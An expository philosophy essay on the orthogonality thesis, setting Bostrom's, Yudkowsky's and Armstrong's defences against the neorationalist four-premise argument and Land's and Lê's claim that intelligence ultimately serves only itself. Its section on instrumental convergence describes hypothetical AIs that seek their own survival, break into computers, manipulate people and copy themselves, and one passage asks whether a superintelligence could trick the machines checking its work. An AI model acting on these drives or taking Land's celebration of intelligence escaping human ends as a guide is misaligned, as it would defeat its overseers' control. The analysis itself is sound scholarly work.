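# Rational agency, the norms of reason and the orthogonality thesis

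## The dispute and its terms

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in possible minds and especially artificial ones, more or less any final goal could in principle go with more or less any level of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. The stock example in the debate, also his, is a machine that is far more capable than any human and has only one fundamental aim, to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can ever affect. It would do physics, run mines and negotiate with people for as long as doing so served that aim, and the ultimate purpose of every project would be paperclips.

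Some people see nothing to rule this case out, because however good an agent is at planning, it could still want paperclips. Others hold that nothing that really reasons could be like that. They argue that a mind able to work out physics could also ask why it should care about paperclips, and would stop caring if it found no good answer.

The choice between these reactions matters in practice. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky ties the thesis to the propositions that people could build a benevolent machine and that, if they tried and failed, the machine would not become benevolent on its own. Anyone who trusts a sufficiently clever machine to realize that it is acting wrongly and change is relying on the second reaction.

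### The parties

Bostrom defends orthogonality, as does Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Nick Land, a philosopher who celebrates the prospect of intelligence escaping human ends, rejects it. He argues that an intelligence that keeps improving itself can ultimately serve only its own improvement. Land is associated with accelerationism, a family of views on which the technological and social forces released by capitalism should be sped up. The opponents of orthogonality most important here, Reza Negarestani, Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale, came from the same milieu but turned against Land. Their position is called rational inhumanism or neorationalism.

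The neorationalists still wanted radical change, but they tied it to reason. Kersten (2023) traces Negarestani's path through criticism of Land's accelerationism, and of Brassier's earlier nihilism, to the Pittsburgh School, a group of American philosophers who treat thinking as a social practice of justifying what one says. Wolfendale's *The Revenge of Reason*, which has a foreword by Brassier and Negarestani, presents neorationalism as a philosophical programme. Negarestani returned to the quarrel with Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he describes intelligence as an organ of collective self-correction. The "inhuman" in "rational inhumanism" means that being human is a commitment to reason, and that reason may go on to revise everything else people believe about what they are.

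### The terms

An agent is something that pursues goals by choosing among actions, though it is not always clear what qualifies. In a March 2026 essay for Aeon magazine, Wolfendale treats it as a convenient analogy when people say a thermostat "decides" to switch on the boiler. A crow that makes a hook to scoop out grubs and a chess program that gives up its queen to set a trap look more like real reasoners to him.

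An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For the paperclip machine, steel, electricity and its own survival are instrumental goals.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the ends are. He deliberately avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include good judgement about ends. The inhumanists include something similar in "intelligence" itself, and much of the dispute is about whether they are then still discussing the same thing as Bostrom.

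A norm is a standard that an act or belief can meet or fail to meet. A juror who convicts on bad evidence, for example, fails to meet one. Laws of nature are different, since a stone cannot fall incorrectly. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, describes the contrast as the difference between acknowledging a law and merely being subject to it. Norms also differ from interests. A card cheat has an interest in winning, but his trick counts as cheating only because it breaks the rules.

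"Reason" here means a justification, as distinct from a cause. Suppose a woman believes that a bridge is unsafe. Her anxious upbringing may have caused the belief, but her reason for it is that two of the cables have rusted through. If someone shows her that the cables are sound, she ought to reconsider. Rational agency is the capacity to act on reasons, which means being able to say why one is doing something, to hear an objection, and to change course because the objection is a good one. Wolfendale stresses that people apply this capacity to their goals as well as to their methods. For example, they ask whether getting rich is worth devoting a life to, as well as how to do it.

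Participants in the dispute also disagree about what a goal is. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung takes the goals of a person or machine to be, roughly, whatever motivates its behaviour or whatever states it wants to achieve. Wolfendale uses the word more strictly. Newson (2026) explains in *Artificial reason*, a review of Wolfendale's book, that Wolfendale counts a system as free only if it can choose which problems to solve. If it cannot, its "goal" is simply what it does, a definition that comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and talk of what it wants is analogy. On this view the paperclip machine would not have a final goal in the way a person has one. It would still turn everything within reach into paperclips, so the stricter usage does not settle whether such a machine could exist or how dangerous it would be.

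Vincent Lê, in Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, observes that both camps accept the gap between "is" and "ought": no list of facts, however long, tells anyone what should be done. (Lê himself thinks both camps are wrong, and argues from Nietzsche that having any goal at all involves pursuing power.) They draw opposite lessons from this. Yudkowsky infers that a machine could answer every factual question, including which action would yield the most paperclips, without ever considering what is justified. An inhumanist can reply that answering factual questions already involves norms, because anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence takes the evidence to support it, and ought to withdraw the conclusion on finding that it doesn't. If the reply is right, even the paperclip machine's thinking about facts involves norms. Otherwise, the machine only has to predict accurately, and whether it "ought"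 to have drawn its conclusions is a question only for observers.

### The inhumanist case in four premises

The argument below is reconstructed from the inhumanists' long, allusive essays, and none of the three writers is committed to its exact wording.

1. Full general intelligence requires sapience.
2. Sapience consists in being bound by norms of reason.
3. Being so bound commits one to revising any end that reasons count against.
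4. A reasoner who recognises such a commitment is moved by it.

The conclusion is that no fully intelligent agent can hold an arbitrary final goal fixed. Sapience is the capacity to make claims and take on commitments for which others can demand reasons, as opposed to sentience, the capacity to sense and respond. A commitment is a claim or intention that obliges its holder to accept what follows from it, and to defend or drop it when someone challenges it.

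The argument shows only that a fully intelligent agent could not hold making paperclips as a "fixed" goal, one beyond question. An agent that listened to every objection, weighed each one honestly and found none convincing would satisfy all four premises and go on making paperclips. To show that the agent must give up the goal, an inhumanist also has to show that good reasons against it exist and that a capable reasoner would come across them. The premises also do not establish where revision leads. Yudkowsky describes an opponent who expects the machine to reject paperclips as stupid and to embrace the value of all sapient life. The inhumanists are committed to something like the first half of that prediction, but the second half would need a separate argument.

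The premises do different jobs, and each can fail while the others stand.

Premise 1 extends the argument from reasoners to powerful machines. Lê reports Negarestani's view that true intelligence must be able to shape and reshape its own goals and norms endlessly, and in Triple Ampersand Negarestani refuses to call any system "superintelligent" if it cannot bind itself by norms. But Premise 1 would be false if some system could out-plan every human being, in chemistry and diplomacy alike, without ever giving or asking for a reason. The other three premises might still be true of people and of some machines, but they would not apply to that system.

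Newson has found a weakness in premise 2, which defines sapience. Wolfendale holds that language is what allows reasoners to go on revising their commitments indefinitely. He also holds that large language models, which produce language fluently, do not really make the inferences that rationality requires and are closer to trained parrots. Sapience must therefore require something besides fluent speech, and Newson asks what it is. Without an answer, premise 2 describes a status but gives no way to tell who has it. The premise could also be false. Perhaps sapience is only an ability, such as keeping track of which statements support which others, and an agent could have it in full without owing anybody an account of itself.

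The texts explicitly support premise 3. Negarestani (2014) writes in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* that any commitment that prevents revision ought to be updated, or discarded if that proves impossible. Wolfendale argues in Aeon that people who let one priority, such as survival, pleasure or self-identity, settle all their other motives are not choosing for themselves, because nature or upbringing fixed that priority for them. Norms of reason plainly govern beliefs and the choice of means, but they may not extend to final goals. If reasons for action do not apply to final goals, a machine could be scrupulous about evidence, abandon every plan that did not work, and still find no reason to give up paperclips as its final goal.

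Newson raises a different problem for the same premise. Wolfendale says that every rational being should care about freedom and its unconstrained growth, and Newson concludes that Wolfendale's free agent has a final goal after all, "the infinite revision of goals". If no reason could count against that goal, then a rational agent can hold at least one end fixed, and the inhumanists must explain why it can't hold any others fixed. They could reply that the exception is not arbitrary, because anyone who revises anything already relies on the freedom to revise. Whether this reply is enough depends on whether an agent could opt out of revision altogether.

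The inhumanists' conclusion depends on premise 4, the premise they argue for least. The first three premises establish at most that a sapient paperclip machine ought to reconsider, while the conclusion is that it would. Negarestani partly closes this gap by holding that agents become rational only by acknowledging norms, so that nobody is bound without some recognition of being bound. The argument still has to get from recognition to action. Negarestani calls an ought a "conceptual compulsion", which can mean two things. A norm might compel as a proof does, in that anyone who follows the proof and still denies its conclusion has made a mistake. Or it might compel as a shove does, by making the person move. The argument works only if norms have at least some of this second kind of force.

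In his discussion of morality, Dung grants that a superintelligent machine would probably be able to reconsider its goal. But it might have no motive to change it, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would probably mean fewer paperclips. The human parallel is the amoralist, someone who understands ethics well enough to teach it but is unmoved by moral judgements. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it, so they answer that the amoralist does not sincerely make the judgement. An inhumanist could say the same of a machine that recites the norms of reason and ignores them. That would save premise 4, but the inhumanist would have to admit that a machine can be clever enough to recite the norms without recognising them. Even a sincere judgement might bring only a faint motive,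 which a strong desire for paperclips would easily outweigh.

### What the argument could show

If all four premises hold for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, the argument refutes the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky insists that the thesis is a claim about possible designs, that at least one of them is a highly intelligent agent that pursues paperclips. Refuting it therefore requires showing that such an agent is impossible. It is not enough to show that most reasoners would give up the goal, or that engineers would find it hard to build one that kept it.

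A second possible result is that the argument narrows the thesis. If premise 1 is false and the rest are true, orthogonality holds for optimisers but fails for sapient agents. Optimisers are systems that search for actions which score highly by some measure, whether or not they can give or ask for reasons. Some writing on the inhumanist side has moved in this direction. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a 2026 essay in Triple Ampersand, keeps answerability to reasons as the criterion of rational agency but accepts that in present AI systems the power to act can grow without anything like sapience. Narrowing the thesis would still have some philosophical importance, because Bostrom's wording covers every possible agent, but it would not reassure anyone worried about the paperclip machine, which may well be only an optimiser.

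An inhumanist who defends premise 1 by defining "intelligence" so that only sapient beings can have it also gets no further than this. Yudkowsky answers such definitions by saying that if a machine can build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy), it makes no practical difference whether anyone agrees to call it intelligent.

The third possibility is that the argument does not undermine the orthogonality thesis, which follows if any one of the last three premises fails. If norms of reason do not bind every sapient agent, do not apply to final goals, or bind agents without motivating them, then a fully sapient agent could understand every argument against making paperclips and still make them. The thesis would then hold for reasoners as well as optimisers.

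## What the orthogonality thesis claims and how it is defended

Bostrom introduces the thesis by describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with these axes, each possible agent is a point, and there are points almost everywhere. His standard wording adds two important hedges, "in principle" and "more or less".

Bostrom uses "in principle" to mean logical possibility. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

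Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's own only if it is connected to whatever makes the agent's decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. Finally, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would probably not stay intelligent for long.

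Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gives a longer and more technical defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer being it might become. (Any consistent formal system that can do enough arithmetic has a Gödel statement, a true statement that the system cannot prove.) If the agent became that being, it could no longer prove the statement. Armstrong also sets aside goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

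*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The post argues that the exceptions rule out so many pairings that they defeat the thesis as worded. That seems right about "freely vary", since for any given mind, endlessly many goals are too complicated to hold. But the excluded goals are either too complex or about the agent's own intelligence, while making paperclips is a simple goal about the outside world. To rule it out, an inhumanist needs some other reason why a very clever agent could not have such a goal.

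### Skill without wisdom

Bostrom's thin sense of intelligence, roughly instrumental rationality, allows for some very strange agents. One, which Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man might still be excellent at getting what he wants, for instance by moving every painful operation to a Tuesday.

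Economists often use "rational" in a similar way. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) explains that a philosopher may call someone irrational for wanting above all to count blades of grass, while an economist asks only whether that person's preferences are orderly and whether they act on them. Bostrom's "intelligence" is closer to the economist's notion, but adds great practical skill. Armstrong goes further and says "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence". He also sets a low bar for having a goal. He counts ice cream among a system's goals if the system ends up making it from very different starting points.

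Bostrom chose this sense because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a machine can be powerful without being wise. The choice invites the complaint that the thesis is trivial, because intelligence defined as skill at reaching ends, whatever they are, is independent of those ends by definition. Armstrong expects that anyone who doubts there are objective moral truths will find the thesis too obvious to need defending. But the definition does not settle whether a mind could become a superb planner without some faculty that also judges its ends, and the inhumanists' case depends on this being impossible.

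### Beliefs that motivate

One objection to the thesis is that if the many truths a superintelligent agent learns include moral ones, and if believing them is enough to motivate any agent, then it will have certain goals whether or not its makers gave it those goals. Hume's theory of motivation would block this objection, because it holds that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. The theory is contested, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on it.

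He first suggests that a standing desire could be strong enough to override whatever motivation the beliefs bring. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* predicts that a committed moral realist would object that true moral beliefs would overwhelm other motives. The realist then has to show that the motivation is that strong, which is harder than showing that it exists.

Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be brilliant at planning and still lack a faculty needed for full rationality or for understanding moral facts. Moral facts might then motivate everyone who fully grasped them but never motivate this agent. But a machine able to negotiate with people would need to know a lot about their morality. A defender can answer that predicting moral judgements differs from making them. *Orthogonality*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes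 a machine that could do extremely well in a written ethics exam and act on none of its answers.

His last and least persuasive reply is that a very capable system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. Anything that predicts and plans must contain something that functions roughly as a belief, and the 2014 post describes a machine without one as hard to imagine.

All three replies are ways the thesis could still be true if beliefs can motivate, but they don't show that a superintelligent paperclip machine is possible. To show that it is, defenders of the thesis describe how such a machine would work.

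### The utility function as a slot

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and existential safety, traces the model behind this argument to the 2000s, when researchers began to treat AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Such an agent has a list of actions, a way of predicting what each would lead to, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. It scores each action by its expected utility:

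Expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose a machine runs a steel mill beside a river and can set the production line to full or half speed. It uses its information about furnaces and chemistry to predict three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability at full speed | Probability at half speed | Paperclip utility | River utility |
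|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes of paperclips, river poisoned | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 tonnes of paperclips, river clean | 0.1 | 0.8 | 40 | 1 |
| Breakdown: no paperclips, river clean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

If the machine uses the paperclip column, full speed scores (0.8 × 100) + (0.1 × 40) + (0.1 × 0) = 84. Half speed scores (0.1 × 100) + (0.8 × 40) + (0.1 × 0) = 42, so the machine runs the line at full speed.

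If the machine uses the river column instead, full speed scores (0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.2 and half speed scores (0.1 × 0) + (0.8 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.9, so it runs the line at half speed. Its behaviour has reversed, but it makes the same predictions and still lists the actions, scores them and picks the best. A machine that knew more chemistry would be better at either job. In this design, nothing in the rest of the program limits which utility function an engineer can give the machine.

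Yudkowsky describes the paperclip maximiser as a machine that considers only factual questions about how many paperclips each plan would produce. It could take a person apart for raw materials without concluding that human life is worthless. When it rewrites its own program, it chooses the new code by how many paperclips would result. *Orthogonality* argues that such a machine is possible by starting with a person who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person can work out how to make a lot of cubes, and won't stop just because the cubes are boring. Another mind could do the same calculations and act directly on the answers.

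The example and both constructions assume that goals and reasoning are separate parts, so that one can be changed without changing the other. The steel mill's goals and reasoning are separate by design, but those of other minds may not be. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. This is a good reason not to picture animals or people as planners that could be given any goal, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could build such a planner.

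Jessica Taylor, in *the obliqueness thesis*, shows that we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour alone. If we double the weight that an expected-utility maximiser gives to every possible world in which, say, it rained yesterday, and halve the utility of every outcome in those worlds, the two changes cancel out. The new agent always chooses as the old one did, although its beliefs and values are both different. An engineer who had written the beliefs and values separately would know which was which, but a brain, or a neural network that has learned from examples, may have no clean division between them.

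### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong knows that many AI designs have no separate utility function, so he tries to defend the thesis without assuming one. He argues first about which agents could exist at all, then about which human-level agents people could build, and finally about superhuman machines.

Armstrong's ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI treats every computable world as a hypothesis, gives simpler worlds exponentially more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can use that measurement as a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue it. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, but Armstrong notes that it has computable approximations.

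Armstrong calls AIXI "the theoretically best agent there is", which is too strong. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all those worlds with those weights, but another agent may do better in a particular world. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of reference computer, which determines which worlds count as simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that with an unfortunate choice AIXI scores close to the minimum on the standard measure of its intelligence, while any computable strategy can score close to the maximum. These results make AIXI a poorer model of perfect intelligence, but they don't suggest that it would be any better at pursuing kind goals than cruel or pointless ones.

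AIXI is also limited because it pursues rewards, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for paperclips. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They proved that a best strategy exists whenever this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future barely affect the total. Without continuity there may be no best strategy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is an exception to "any goal", though a mild one, since a sensible agent would settle for the 0.99 it gets by pressing at step 100. Wyeth and Hutter's agents still score only their own actions and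 observations, so anyone who wanted one to make paperclips would have to express that goal as a score on its history.

To get from AIXI to machines that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like being a goal G and asking it to design a realistic agent that would pursue G. If it succeeds, an intelligent agent with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some G it would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would fail to design such an agent, and that no training or evolution could ever produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. But most of them, as he acknowledges, follow from the claim that no such agent is possible. They therefore show how much a denier is committed to, but they don't give a separate reason to think the denier is wrong.

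One item on the list does have independent support. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that a well-resourced human society could not achieve G even if it were highly motivated to, and Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. People can organise themselves around almost anything if the reward or threat is large enough, but they are then pursuing G as a means to something else, and the inhumanist argument is about final goals.

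In the second step, Armstrong supposes that people can build human-level AI and considers what goals they could give it. He begins with the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. A machine could have any goal that a person has ever had, most obviously if it copied that person's brain. Engineers could then extend this range by rewarding a saintly machine for ever more saintly behaviour, or by taking a mind devoted to saving lives in distant countries and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

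One of Armstrong's proposals starts from a person held at gunpoint, who will work hard and cleverly at whatever the gunman wants. The gunman and the victim could be two parts of a single program. The gunman part can be quite simple, since it only has to check whether paperclips are appearing and punish the victim part if they aren't. The whole program would then pursue paperclips intelligently. For this to work, Armstrong has to stipulate that the victim part values its own survival, or something else the gunman part controls, above everything else. An inhumanist would object that a real reasoner could question that value too. The proposal still shows that a reasoner can work for a goal it doesn't share.

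The third step concerns superhuman machines, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. He distinguishes two ways it could fail. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have. Against convergence, he argues that a builder with goal G would want its creation to share G, would see the danger of drift, and would do everything it could to prevent it. Convergence requires all such builders to fail, even when they know about the danger. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness. The inhumanists are closer to incompleteness, since their argument leaves open where revision would lead.

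His argument from oracles applies to both. An oracle is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If a human-level machine with goal G can query an oracle about each of its options and act on the best answer, the two together amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who denies the thesis must hold that oracles are impossible, or that they would stop working when connected to machines with certain goals. The argument is weaker if the oracle can only assess plans that the other machine generates, because a human-level machine would never generate many of the best ones. An oracle that can also answer "What is the best way to make paperclips?" avoids this problem. Someone who denies the thesis then has to explain why a system that predicts the effects of any plan could not also search for plans.

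Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must also accept some further claims. A superintelligence must always be able to trick a committee of human-level machines that checks its work, however thorough they are. It must also be impossible to hire a benevolent superintelligence to pursue G for one day in return for something it values, switch it off that evening, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. He admits that such methods may fail, but the denier has to say that all of them will, including any nobody has thought of yet.

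### Possible, easy or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weak form, in Yudkowsky's terms, is only the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. One argument for it is the number of possible designs. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false. Yudkowsky concedes that the same reasoning would support the possibility of brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and that a sceptic could expect such minds to be weak or defective in other ways. The constructions are better evidence, because they show how a mind could want paperclips without thinking any worse.

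A commenter on Yudkowsky's page raised the similar case of circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. There are so many possible minds that some powerful ones would seem to have such preferences, yet an agent that kept trading in circles would get nowhere. Yudkowsky replied that his later arguments do not extend to such agents, and that the thesis loses nothing important by excluding them. The case does show that good reasoning limits an agent's goals, at least by requiring them to be consistent with one another. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is consistent, so the inhumanists' position requires that reason rule out some consistent goals as well.

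The strong form is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the task itself. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning how to make lots of them, and according to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well. Goals that no one could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, don't count against the thesis. Yudkowsky says the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because a blind spot kept it from noticing that they are pointless, while a superintelligence working for pay had no blind spot and was cleverer as a result. A somewhat less intelligent paperclip maximiser could still exist in that case.

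Taylor rejects the strong form for other reasons. Exact expected-utility calculations are intractable in a complicated world, so real agents depend on shortcuts. She argues that how closely an agent's values fit the expected-utility formula depends partly on how intelligent it is. She also points out that an agent states its goals in terms of what it believes exists. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a creature of roughly human intelligence but might be awkward for a mind that thinks in terms of future physics. But she doesn't think all goals converge as intelligence rises, and says something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible.

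The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in comments on Yudkowsky's page, objected to readers who gave the thesis a 99% probability. He thinks the only robust argument for it is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, and little about efficiency follows from this. For example, a large system may be unable to confine its goals to one small part and use general-purpose machinery everywhere else, in which case more complicated goals would take more resources to pursue. This would be bad news, since human values seem to him much more likely than paperclips to be at a disadvantage.

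Neither form is a claim about which agents people are likely to build. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), takes the thesis to mean that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That could be true even if developers nearly always succeeded in giving their machines decent goals. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise separates the thesis from the question of which goals are easy to instil, and says that every method of growing an AI will favour some goals over others. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. If he is right, that is a separate reason for worry, which depends on facts about engineering.

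One can therefore accept the thesis as Bostrom words it and still expect paperclip maximisers never to appear. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay inspired by Land, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is a possible mind, but argues that in a world of competing, self-improving machines the winners would be those that pursue intelligence itself.

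## Land's argument that intelligence can serve only itself

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have themselves observed that very different goals call for many of the same means. Nick Land concludes from this that the shared means are the only real goals, and that a mind devoted to improving itself will defeat any mind that serves something else.

### Drives that most goals share

In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will want to improve itself. Self-improvement is unusually valuable because it makes an agent better at reaching its goals for the whole of its future.

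On his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. If it learns about the internet, it has a reason to break into other computers and use them to play better. It also has reasons to manipulate people who control useful resources and to rewrite its own algorithms. Depending on how its designers encoded its values, it may want to copy itself so that the copies can play too. Each of these steps leads to better chess, so the robot needs no greed or ambition to take them.

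In passages from *Superintelligence* that Lê quotes in *What AI Wants*, Bostrom argues that a wide range of final goals will lead agents to pursue similar intermediate goals. He calls this pattern instrumental convergence. For example, most agents have a reason to stay in existence so that they can keep working towards whatever they want.

These tendencies have exceptions. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* points out that a gain in intelligence may take more time and computing power than it is worth. A perfectly rational agent would then do better to pursue its goal with the intelligence it already has, or to buy better sensors.

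Instrumental convergence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The chess robot and the paperclip machine both seek computers, but for different purposes.

### Land's step from means to ends

Land rejects that last distinction. In his 2013 blog post *Against Orthogonality*, he lists self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity as "Omohundro drives" and claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Pollack quotes the post at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

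He supports this with a claim about natural history: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Pollack, who finds this claim plausible but rejects Land's conclusion, gives altruism, loyalty and love as examples. If nature is all there is, these values took hold because they helped social mammals pass on their genes, and people now experience them as worthwhile in themselves.

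Even if that history is right, it doesn't support Land's conclusion. Evolution may explain why a mother loves her child, but she loves the child for its own sake, not as a way to spread her genes. This final goal isn't on Land's list. If useful drives can grow into love and loyalty, they can presumably grow into many other things. Land needs a reason to think that only one of the resulting goals can last.

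Land expects an intelligence that works on improving itself to out-compete one that serves an outside goal, because intelligence improves an agent's use of every other means. The only stable motive would then be what he calls the "will to think".

Land develops this idea in another post, *Will-to-Think*, by changing a familiar thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways that he could understand only after taking it. Land asks whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and argues that anyone who says yes is contradicting themselves. He also argues that anyone who considers whether to obey the will to think is already obeying it, and that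 those who refuse to think will lose to those who think.

But Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would accept. Thinking about a question also does not commit anyone to valuing thought above everything else. For example, a student can think hard about whether to become a philosopher and sensibly decide to become a nurse.

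In *Stupid Monsters*, Land adds that thinking happens only when something drives it, and that nobody has ever managed to enslave a powerful mind to an outside purpose. Natural selection favoured reproduction, for example, but produced people who use contraception. This is good evidence that a crude process can fail to instil the goal it selects for, but it does little to show that minds which escape such a goal turn to intelligence instead, since people who use contraception mostly still want sex, comfort and company.

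Thinking does need a motive, but the motive can be a desire for something other than thinking. Bostrom makes an exception to the orthogonality thesis for minds that want to be stupid. Land in effect extends that exception to every goal except intelligence, but a machine that wants only to make paperclips has good reason to stay intelligent, because intelligence helps it make more of them.

### Lê's argument from willing the means

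Vincent Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), which defends Land against Negarestani, gives an argument that doesn't depend on competition. The argument is roughly that an agent that pursues a goal unintelligently will fail, so no agent can pursue any goal without also pursuing intelligence. Particular goals differ, but all agents share this one. Lê concludes that every agent really wants intelligence, and that its supposed final goal is only a means to becoming more intelligent. Lê quotes Land's summary: "To will the end—whatever the end—is to will the means, automatically."

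On this view, a fully reflective machine would realise that the goal its programmers gave it had always been a means of self-improvement. It would then put all its resources into improving itself.

Lê's later work bases the argument on Nietzsche's "will to power". In *What AI Wants*, power means something like creativity, cunning and mastery. Nietzsche contrasts beings that use power to survive with a higher type that pursues power for its own sake and would sacrifice itself so that something more inventive could exist. Lê uses this contrast to rank the drives Bostrom describes, treating a machine's drive to protect itself and its programmed goal as secondary and its drive to grow in power as fundamental. In *Artificial Will*, published by Urbanomic, he concludes that acquiring means is the "true transcendental end of intelligence". "Transcendental" here refers to what an agent must have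 to will anything at all.

The argument does not justify ranking intelligence above survival. If a means becomes the real end because every goal requires it, then survival is as much a real end as intelligence, since a destroyed machine cannot pursue anything. Agents normally choose between means by looking to a further goal. A paperclip machine choosing between a laboratory and a protective wall can work out which would lead to more paperclips. A machine whose only goal was to acquire means could not choose this way, because how useful something is depends on what it is for.

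According to Lê, orthogonalists and inhumanists both wrongly deny that intelligence has any built-in ends because they accept the gap between "is" and "ought". They believe that finding such ends in intelligence would mean deriving values from facts. In a 2025 seminar talk on the same theme, Lê describes the remaining difference between the two groups as small. Both hold that an intelligence could pursue any value, but the inhumanists deny that it could ever be locked into pursuing just one.

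But whether every agent ultimately wants power is a question of fact, so Lê can argue that it does without crossing the gap between "is" and "ought". Bostrom says that intelligent agents tend to share certain drives. He denies only that these are their final goals, and Lê has to show that this is a mistake. The gap would matter if Lê claimed that a machine should want power, and he comes close to this when he calls power "the sole end that is worthy of it".

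His 2024 Monash University thesis is more cautious. It raises the possibility that more fundamental drives could override the ends that Bostrom and Negarestani expect an artificial general intelligence to pursue. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, since power for its own sake is one of the many final goals an agent could have.

### A universal means need not be an end

Negarestani replied to Land in December 2025, in an openly polemical essay for Triple Ampersand. Among other things, he disputes Land's claim that whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, Land's name for a pure, oracle-like intelligence, and that Pythia is therefore what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that oxygen is what he really wants. He thinks the word "want" changes meaning during Land's argument, referring first to a goal, then to something that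 anyone pursuing the goal has to go through, and finally to a supposed true desire.

Land appeals to the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued that people can often produce more by using a less direct method. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but much more afterwards. Negarestani points out that the less direct method is still only a means, because the fisherman is making the net to catch fish, however long it takes.

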